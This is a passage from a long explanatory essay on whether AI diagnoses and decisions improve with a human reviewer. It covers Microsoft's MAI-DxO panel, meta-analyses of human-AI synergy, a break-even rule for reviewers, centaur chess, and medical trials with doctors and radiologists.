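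Nori and colleagues give an example of what the roles add. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

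In the 2026 version, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The researchers also added 325 cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

Most of this accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short prompt. The panel raised that by about four points and cut the cost of tests, which had been $8,400 per case, by about $3,000. It helped some models more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, went from 46% to almost 69%, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5.5 went from 72% to almost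 87%. The panel made hardly any difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 on the emergency cases.

A doctor or a model can become more accurate by ordering more tests, so cost matters in the comparison. In the 2025 version, physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case, and o3 by itself spent $7,850 to get 78.6% right. One setting of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for about $2,400, making it both more accurate and cheaper than the physicians. For the 2026 version, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* cites Microsoft's estimate that the system's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' did.

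In Becker and Murphy's terms, the system gets much of the benefit of a large team with very little of the coordination cost. Running the model cost about 15 cents per case in 2025, and its five simulated doctors are always available and have no disputes over pay. But because one model plays all five roles, they could easily all overlook the same disease, whereas five people who trained in different departments will make somewhat different mistakes.

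### General models and specialised ones

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether training a model for a single medical field or task is worthwhile if one general model can cover all of medicine. Much of that evidence concerns general models that newer ones have since replaced.

*DxDirector* describes a model built to run a diagnosis from start to finish. It has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. On 26,018 cases, it was more accurate than general models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, some of them nearly 100 times its size. It also beat two much larger medical models, so medical knowledge alone can't explain its advantage. The model may have learned how to conduct an investigation, which Microsoft's panel also adds to a general model.

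The result can depend on how one counts a correct answer. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* compares ChatGPT-4o with clinicians and with CapyEngine, a tool built for mental disorders, on 35 exam questions.

| | Correct diagnosis in the top 10 | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 100% | 31% |
| CapyEngine | 63% | 49% |
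| Clinicians | 83% | 57% |

ChatGPT-4o, the general model, always included the right disorder on its list but was poor at picking it out. A clinician who wants to be reminded of possibilities would prefer it, but a patient who wants one answer would probably be better off with a clinician. With only 35 questions, though, the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

### Which doctors should AI have to beat?

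In a 2025 Microsoft study, Nori and colleagues compared AI with 21 generalist physicians from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers barred them from using search engines, other online sources or AI, because the cases are online and a search might turn up the answer. On average, the physicians got 19.9% of the cases right, and the best of them got 41%.

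Critics objected that doctors don't work like this. For the 2026 version, the researchers let physicians use textbooks and the internet (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026), and the system's apparent advantage shrank considerably.

| Generalist physicians | Physicians correct | MAI-DxO correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
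| Journal cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases, with references | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

The claim that the system is "up to four times" as accurate as doctors comes from the top row. Access to references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap on the journal cases, almost a quarter. The lack of references was a fair objection, but it can't explain the remaining 47 points.

The physicians still had no colleagues to ask, and the study included no specialists. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer would normally refer the patient, usually rightly, but the test gave no credit for referrals. Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team.

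A hospital team would look far better, and in one sense would score 100%, since the test treats the published diagnoses as correct and doctors reached those diagnoses with their colleagues and laboratories. This comparison is unfair in the other direction, because the teams may have taken weeks and the journal had no reason to choose cases that nobody solved. A good team's true score on fresh cases must lie between 36% and 100%, and Microsoft's study doesn't show whether it is above or below 83%.

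Breast screening offers a comparison with specialists. In the Stockholm trial, AI alone led to 246 detected cancers, while the usual reading by two breast radiologists led to 250. The AI found nearly as many cancers as two specialists, which could save a lot of money, but it was not several times more accurate than doctors. The task is also much narrower than general diagnosis, so a specialist has less to gain from knowing about other fields.

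*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues more broadly that text-only tests handicap physicians and are therefore scientifically invalid. Physicians do lose information when they can't see or touch the patient. But this criticism applies less to Microsoft's test than to most, because physicians could ask for any examination finding. It's also hard to believe that meeting the patients would have more than doubled their score on rare diseases. The handicap could matter more in an emergency department, where the gap is smaller and a patient's appearance can show how urgent the case is.

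Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records have the same error rate, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly would be marked wrong on almost a fifth of them. The sample also left out patients who went straight to intensive care and those without an identifiable complaint.

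More importantly, none of the journal patients was healthy, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. Generalists spend much of their time recognising that a symptom such as a headache is not a sign of serious illness. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would do well on these cases but would raise many harmful false alarms in a family practice.

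Microsoft's system should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get. In a remote clinic with one family doctor and no specialist within reach, that care is roughly what a generalist who can look things up would provide, and Microsoft's results suggest that the system could help a great deal with hard cases. In a large hospital, specialists can consult each other, so any benefit may mostly be reaching the same diagnosis sooner and with fewer tests. Microsoft plans to test the system next at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, where consenting patients will use it alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

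## Does AI do better alone than with a person?

A test like Microsoft's, which compares doctors with an AI, can't show what would happen if a doctor saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. The doctor might correct some of the AI's mistakes but might also overrule it when it was right. To find out which happens more, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have twice pooled experiments on people working with AI.

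### Two meta-analyses

For the first analysis, published in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These described 106 experiments, with 370 results covering the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

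The second analysis, from October 2026, covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents did nearly all of the work, screening 15,495 records, reading the promising papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an agent built on a rival company's model check another 30. That agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no errors in the figures it checked. The samples were small, so some errors probably got through.

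The table gives the average results as Hedges' g.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Number of results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

Both analyses found augmentation but no synergy, although they have almost no studies in common. The −0.35 is the less reliable of the two negative figures, because its 171 results come from only 54 experiments. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrank it to −0.20.

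In the first analysis, the person outperformed the AI in 121 of the 370 results, so the negative figures are not proof that the AI would have done better alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared the person and AI together with the AI alone in every case, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.30, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.62). Removing the person from all of these tasks would therefore have gained an employer nothing on average, and might well have lowered performance.

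The results differed greatly depending on whether the AI or the person did better alone. When the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54), but when the person did better, adding the AI improved on the person's own result (g = 0.46). The case for removing people is therefore fairly strong for tasks on which the AI already outperforms them, but there is no such case for other tasks.

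The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose among set options or estimate a number, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the AI.

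That doesn't always work. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study of adverts for beauty products. Adverts made entirely by AI raised the share of people who clicked by 19%, while adverts that experts made and AI then edited did worse than adverts the experts made alone. The researchers didn't test having experts edit the AI's work, which is probably the more natural way to use an expert.

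Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on individual features in the AI's analysis of a patient before the AI made the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 93%. In another, the AI classified images when its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and passed the rest to a person. Accuracy was 67% for people, 75% for the AI and 84% for both together. In the third, AI-drafted summaries that people edited scored lower than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7).

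The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work. This result is promising but tentative, because the analysis tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Reviews, birds and satellite images

The hotel-review and bird experiments help to explain why it matters whether people or the AI do better alone. People alone did worse than the AI on the hotel reviews, and adding them to the AI lowered its accuracy from 73% to 69%. On the birds, where people alone did better than the AI, adding them raised accuracy from 73% to 90%.

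In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people online to classify 30 items each. The researchers simulated the AI, choosing its answers so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although they told participants it was 90%.

Some people also saw a warning whenever an item belonged to a difficult group, for instance that the AI was only 20% accurate on items in that group. The combined scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the people who saw these warnings. Without the warnings, the AI's advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy in either task.

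One of the difficult groups was two kinds of woodpecker. People told them apart reasonably well on their own but did worse after seeing the AI's answers, because they trusted it when it was wrong. The warnings reversed this drop. Someone who knows that the AI confuses woodpeckers can look at the picture again and decide for themselves.

When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, warnings that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them do better on the flagged reviews, presumably because they couldn't tell which were fake either. They improved only by following the AI more often on reviews without a warning.

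Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so they could have reversed the AI's answer whenever they saw a warning. If they had done that and accepted all its other answers, they would have got 26 of the 30 right (19 + 3 + 4), or 87%. Simple software could apply the same rule without a person.

People who are better than the AI don't always improve with its help, however. In a third task, classifying satellite images, people scored about 90% alone, and the AI's help made no significant difference. They had little room to improve and already noticed most of the AI's mistakes. Each group had only about 25 people, so the sizes of all these effects are rough. On the bird task, the gain over people working alone could be anything from 0 to 16 points.

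### When does a reviewer help?

A little algebra shows how a competent reviewer can make a good AI worse. Suppose that the AI gets a share *p* of cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every answer, corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones, and spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing them. The share of errors left is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is lower than *p*, the AI's own error rate, only if

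*p* · *d* > (1 − *p*) · *f*

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds. Solving for *p* gives a break-even point of *f*/(*d* + *f*). If the AI's error rate is below that, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

For a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5) and makes 1 in 20 of its right answers wrong (*f* = 0.05), the break-even point is an AI error rate of 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

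| AI's error rate alone | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 5.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When the AI's error rate is 2%, it gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who caught every error would leave 4.9% of the answers wrong by changing right ones. An employer who tested the arrangement only when the AI's error rate was 30% could keep paying for the reviewer after the rate fell to 2%, when review nearly triples it.

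A sensible reviewer would overrule a better AI less often. In signal detection theory, *d* is a hit rate and *f* is a false-alarm rate, so this reviewer has a d′ of about 1.6. The reviewer could keep the same d′ and adopt a stricter criterion for overruling the AI, but even the best possible criterion could only reduce the error rate from 2% to about 1.95%, an improvement hardly anyone would pay for.

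The rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. If the errors the reviewer catches do *k* times as much harm as the ones the reviewer adds, the condition becomes *k* · *p* · *d* > (1 − *p*) · *f*. Ignoring wages, a reviewer for the AI with a 2% error rate is worth having if *k* is at least 4.9. It could easily be that high where a few of the AI's mistakes are disastrous and most of the reviewer's are trivial.

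### Overruling a lie detector

People reject many of an AI's right answers when they judge whether someone is lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each read ten short statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half of the statements were lies. Each statement came with an AI's rating, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true, and people then gave their own rating on the same scale. As in the bird experiment, the AI was fictitious. The ratings shown to one group were right 89% of the time and those shown to the other were right 54% of the time. The researchers told each group how accurate its AI was.

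The researchers measured performance by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1.

| | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People using the accurate AI lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Those using the inaccurate AI did not significantly improve on it. The study had no group without AI, but unaided people performed at about chance in earlier research, so the accurate AI probably helped people a lot. That would make this another case of augmentation without synergy.

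People were especially unwilling to accept accusations of lying. When the accurate AI rated a statement as a lie, they moved the rating an average of 17 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale, but when it rated a statement as true, they moved the rating only 3 points towards "lie". They also made the largest changes to the accusations the AI was most confident about.

Some of that is probably an artefact of the slider, which started in the middle, so anyone who moved it only a little would end up far from an extreme rating and close to a hesitant one. But when the AI called a statement true, the size of people's disagreement didn't grow with its confidence, so the slider can't be the whole explanation. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and dislike accusing anyone of lying.

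That reluctance can be reasonable, since a false accusation may do more harm than a missed lie, but it doesn't explain the lower AUC. If everyone had raised every rating by the same amount, the order of the statements, and so the AUC, would have stayed the same. People must also have changed the order, and on balance their changes made it less accurate.

No real lie detector is as reliable as the invented one. Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of existing programs at 60% to 90%, and those programs do worse on unfamiliar kinds of statement. People can also make a real program less accurate. In a 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its answers.

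### When did people stop helping at chess?

In chess, human partners contributed less as machines improved. Gwern dated the decline to about 2007, but the date depends on how much time the players had to think.

In 2005 people could still add a great deal to a chess computer's play. That June, an online chess tournament let players use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, were both knocked out before the quarter-finals. The last machine playing without human help lost heavily to a grandmaster who was using a weaker machine, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

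Two American amateurs with three computers won a freestyle chess tournament in 2005. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, typical of club players, but they beat teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). The former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method (quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*).

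*Modeling the Centaur* describes the teams of 2005 to 2008 as better than the best people and the best machines alone. The evidence from their moves is mixed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves in games from those years. Teams with people produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choices. But when Regan measured how bad the mistakes were, the teams did slightly worse than machines alone. Many of the best machine performances came from matches with more thinking time, so the comparison is a little unfair to the teams.

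By June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own could finish first in the qualifying stage of one of these tournaments, ahead of more than a hundred other entrants (ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had cited chess teams as a model for future jobs, wrote that they might be losing their advantage. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), Cowen lists what the person contributed:

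- steering the program towards promising moves
- making it look harder at positions where different programs disagreed
- deciding how long it should spend on a move
- preparing traps based on the opponent's known openings

All of this takes time. Players whom Cowen cites thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, but still did when they had a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, people had been useless for years. In a large 2017 tournament, a program playing alone came first, and the best team with a person came third.

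Cowen expected choosing between programs to be the person's longest-lasting contribution. This became harder as the programs improved, because the person had to search deeper to find positions on which the programs seriously disagreed. By 2024, another program was making that choice, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

People may still add value in very slow games. In the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player says they do, for instance by finding a mistake in a book of openings and steering the opponent into it. That is one player's opinion, and programs have become much stronger since people first made this argument.

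This is roughly what the break-even rule predicts. As the program's errors became rarer, the person had fewer to correct, but an occasional misclick or bad hunch still did as much harm. People remained useful for longer in slow games because they had more time to check a hunch before acting on it.

In the comments on avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs*, one reader objects to generalising from games like chess, which have limited options and no hidden information, to everything people do. Gwern replies that Cowen and Kasparov generalised freely from chess when the results favoured people. That complaint is fair, but the objection still stands. Unlike a chess program, which has all the relevant information about a position, software that assesses insurance claims has only what someone has put in the file.

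### Would the same thing happen at work?

The people in the hotel-review, bird and lie-detection experiments also had no information beyond the review, picture or statement that the AI had supposedly judged. If an AI already makes good use of all of that material, a person who sees nothing else has little to add.

Suppose instead that an AI wrongly rejects 5% of insurance claims, three-fifths of them because the file is missing a relevant fact, such as a flood that closed the local garage. A reviewer who knows the missing facts, and otherwise leaves the AI's decisions alone, would cut the error rate from 5% to 2%. This reviewer has a high *d* and an *f* of zero, but doesn't have to be cleverer than the AI. The advantage disappears once the AI has the same information, but in many workplaces nobody writes it down.

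Researchers also chose tasks that suit an experiment. The 2024 analysis included only tasks that the AI could do alone and that the researchers could score, and 336 of its 370 results came from choosing an option or estimating a number. Much office work isn't like that. Kahn describes a legal research test, run by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which lawyers scored 69%, ChatGPT 74% and the best specialised product 78%. A lawyer at the law firm Quinn Emanuel says AI now writes the first drafts of legal memos there and junior lawyers check them. The Vals AI test, as Kahn describes it, compared the products with lawyers who had ordinary search tools, so it can't show whether that checking helps.

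Results also varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of −0.23, so roughly two in five should be positive. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 results (44%) showed synergy. An employer therefore can't tell from the average whether a particular job would show it.

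The average also rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. The −0.35 for generative AI suggests that this improvement either didn't last or came from differences in what researchers studied.

Synergy is also a demanding standard because the researcher picks the better of the person and the AI after seeing both scores. Suppose the two are equally good and each score is the average of 25 people or 25 runs. Each average will typically be off by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the higher one will be too high by about 0.11 on average. The combination then looks worse than the "better" one even if all three are equal. A bias of that size could explain a fair part of the −0.23, but not most of the −0.54 in tasks where the AI was better.

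An employer usually has to choose before knowing whether the person or the AI is better. Keeping both may then be a sensible precaution, since the combination did much better than the person alone and, on average, at least as well as the AI alone. A trial comparing the person, the AI and the two together would be better, and it needn't cost much for a task people do thousands of times.

### Feedback and practice

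Most people in these experiments had little chance to learn how to use the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. They found out whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 studies.

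Berger and colleagues estimated synergy at 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and the evidence for a difference was weak. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explains its answers | Synergy (g) | 95% interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. People who find out when answers were wrong can start to learn which explanations to trust, but without that feedback they may just become more trusting. This would also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found no overall effect of explanations on synergy.

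None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. The studies that provided feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks, and the positive figure is based on only 24 results. Settling whether feedback causes synergy would take an experiment.

Feedback is also slow or missing in many jobs, including radiology and legal document review. Where the right answers arrive quickly, the developer can use them to improve the AI as well, which leaves fewer errors for the person to catch.

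Using data on individual cases from three of the studies, Berger and colleagues found that people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, as long as the task gave them useful clues. This reduces the harm a reviewer does, but a reviewer who learns only to agree with the AI can at best match the AI's performance alone. To do better than the AI, people have to learn which of its answers to doubt and be able to find the right answer themselves, as they could with the woodpeckers but not with the hotel reviews.

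## What has medicine found when it tested doctors, AI and both together?

The people who judged hotel reviews and lies with an AI's help had no special skill at either task. Doctors have years of training and strong reasons to be right, so they might be better at telling good AI advice from bad. Researchers have tested doctors alone, AI alone and the two together in quite a few trials, though mostly on written cases and old scans, where no patient's care depended on the answer.

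### Diagnosis from written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) started much of the debate. In late 2023 the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

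Doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

The 92% is GPT-4's score on a 19-point scale, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 points, and many of the others were for writing out the evidence, which a chatbot does at length. A doctor who recognised the disease at once and wrote little would have scored badly. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through the six cases, using instructions that the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors had to write their own instructions, and more than a quarter of them had used a chatbot at most once.

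Nobody knows why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

### Trained doctors and a redesigned tool

If doctors didn't know how to use a chatbot, training should help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken an AI course covering language models. Those who could use a model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only the usual references. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it.

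This is a much larger benefit than Goh and colleagues found, but the trial can't show that the course produced it, because every doctor in it took the course. The Pakistani doctors also scored far lower without AI than the American ones had, which left more room for improvement.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues changed the tool instead, instructing GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. They used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. Some of the 70 American doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the rest gave theirs first. Doctors scored 85% with the AI as a first opinion, 82% with it as a second opinion, and 75% with the usual references. The AI alone scored about 90%, not significantly better than either group using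 it.

The 75% comes from the answers that doctors in the second-opinion group gave before they saw the AI's, so their rise to 82% includes any benefit from considering the case a second time. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, their scores improved in 36% of cases and got worse in 8%.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was shown them first, and 3% of the time when it wasn't. This sometimes happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the AI's analysis before entering the doctor's.

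Diagnosis usually has a right answer, but choosing a treatment often means weighing several reasonable options. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients, and graders scored their answers against criteria that experts had agreed on. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The doctors using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, so some of their gain may have come from thinking or writing for longer.

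The table includes these trials and one from Google. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists them together. In Google's trial, 20 doctors worked on 302 difficult journal cases, and an answer counted as correct if the right disease was among ten suggestions. The last column shows how much of the AI's lead over unaided doctors disappeared when doctors could use it.

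| Trial | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, Google | 44% | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| Diagnosis, trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |
| Diagnosis, AI as second opinion | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Diagnosis, AI as first opinion | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Managing patients | 36% | 43% | 44% | 91% |

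In every row, the AI alone did at least as well as the doctors using it, so none of these trials shows synergy. All of them show augmentation, except perhaps the first. The differences between AI alone and doctors with AI are often too uncertain to show that removing the doctor would raise the score, but nothing here suggests that it would lower it.

Most of these trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. By the break-even rule, doctors can add less to a newer model that makes fewer mistakes, unless they have also become much better at judging when to overrule it.

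### Letting the AI have the last word

In all of these trials the doctor gave the final answer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Lam and colleagues had AI models give it instead. They gave five models 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, first alone and then with lists of possible diagnoses from resident doctors, who are still training in a specialty. The models put the correct diagnosis first more often when they had the combined lists of several doctors. A single doctor's list sometimes helped and sometimes made the model worse.

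This fits what Everett and colleagues saw. One doctor's wrong guess can mislead the model, but several doctors are less likely to make the same one. It also shows that people can improve a result without approving it. A hospital could collect ideas from its doctors and then use the model's answer unchanged, though asking several doctors about every patient would cost more than asking one.

The residents also did better after seeing the list from the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. The study included only 35 cases and no senior doctors, so its results justify testing the arrangement further but not adopting it.

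### What happens when researchers pool the trials

Combining trial results hasn't settled much so far, because few of the trials measure the same thing. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten suitable studies of clinicians working with language models. Two of them used combined scores for diagnosis and management, and on average AI raised these by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 9.1). But with only two studies to go on, another such study could be expected to find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

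Wang and colleagues also found that AI improved the quality of medical notes, but that roughly 26% to 36% of the notes contained factual errors. Using AI didn't save time overall.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) included more studies by looking only at accuracy. Across 15 studies and 498 doctors, language models improved diagnosis by a Hedges' g of 0.20, a small effect that is about a third of the average gain Vaccaro and colleagues found across all kinds of task. The paper compared doctors with and without AI, so it does not show how the AI would have done alone.

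### How radiologists misread the software

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at what goes wrong when an expert gets advice from a machine. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimate the probability of various problems. The radiologists saw either the image alone or the image with the software's estimates, the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The software, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, used only the image.

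The researchers scored the radiologists and the software against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the experiment, but access to its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to the clinical history reduced their errors by about 4%.

When the radiologists could see the software's estimates, their own estimates moved 18% closer to them. This helped when the software rated a problem as very unlikely, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the software's estimate was uncertain or the radiologist was already confident. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

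Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the software's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence from their own reading even though both were based on the same image.

Suppose 20% of similar patients have a certain lung problem, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the problem as in those without it. This raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. The software then reports equally strong evidence. If that evidence comes from something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If it comes from the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%.

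| | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software found something new | 80% | 67% |
| Software found the same shadow | 50% | 67% |

The radiologist in the table always treats the software's evidence as new, but lets it double the odds instead of quadrupling them. The resulting estimate of 67% is too low in one case and too high in the other. Agarwal and colleagues show that counting the same evidence twice can make the software's advice harmful, but giving the software too little weight can't do so by itself, because the radiologist's estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

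The software alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that correctly combined its estimates with the radiologists' would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the software lacked, but they couldn't contribute it by looking at the software's estimate and adjusting their own. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the software alone.

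*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests a rule of this kind on data from 159 of the same radiologists. The rule assigns each case to the software, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist with the software. When the radiologist's time is given no weight, the rule beats using the best single arrangement for every case, but only by 0.025 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. As the radiologist's time is given more weight, the rule sends more cases to the software, and eventually all of them.

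The experiment has limits. The five experts might be wrong, and they had the clinical history, which the software lacked. The software also dates from 2019, and a newer program might do better from the image alone. One that could also use the history would remove part of the radiologists' advantage.

Radiologists may also be better at correcting some of the AI's errors than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how they used AI in ordinary practice to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They accepted the AI's result more readily when it found no clot than when it found one, much as people resisted the lie detector's result when it indicated that someone was lying. But later scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they found a clot the AI had missed than when they rejected one it had reported. A hospital might therefore gain more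 from having radiologists look for clots the AI missed than from letting them reject the ones it reports.

### Mammograms with one reader or none

The largest trials are in breast screening. They test whether using AI lets a programme safely drop one of the usual two readers, a more practical question than whether a radiologist should see the software's opinion. Dropping one would save a great deal of expert time. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

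In MASAI, the Swedish trial of 105,934 women, software chose which scans needed a second radiologist. This cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten scans had one reader instead of two.

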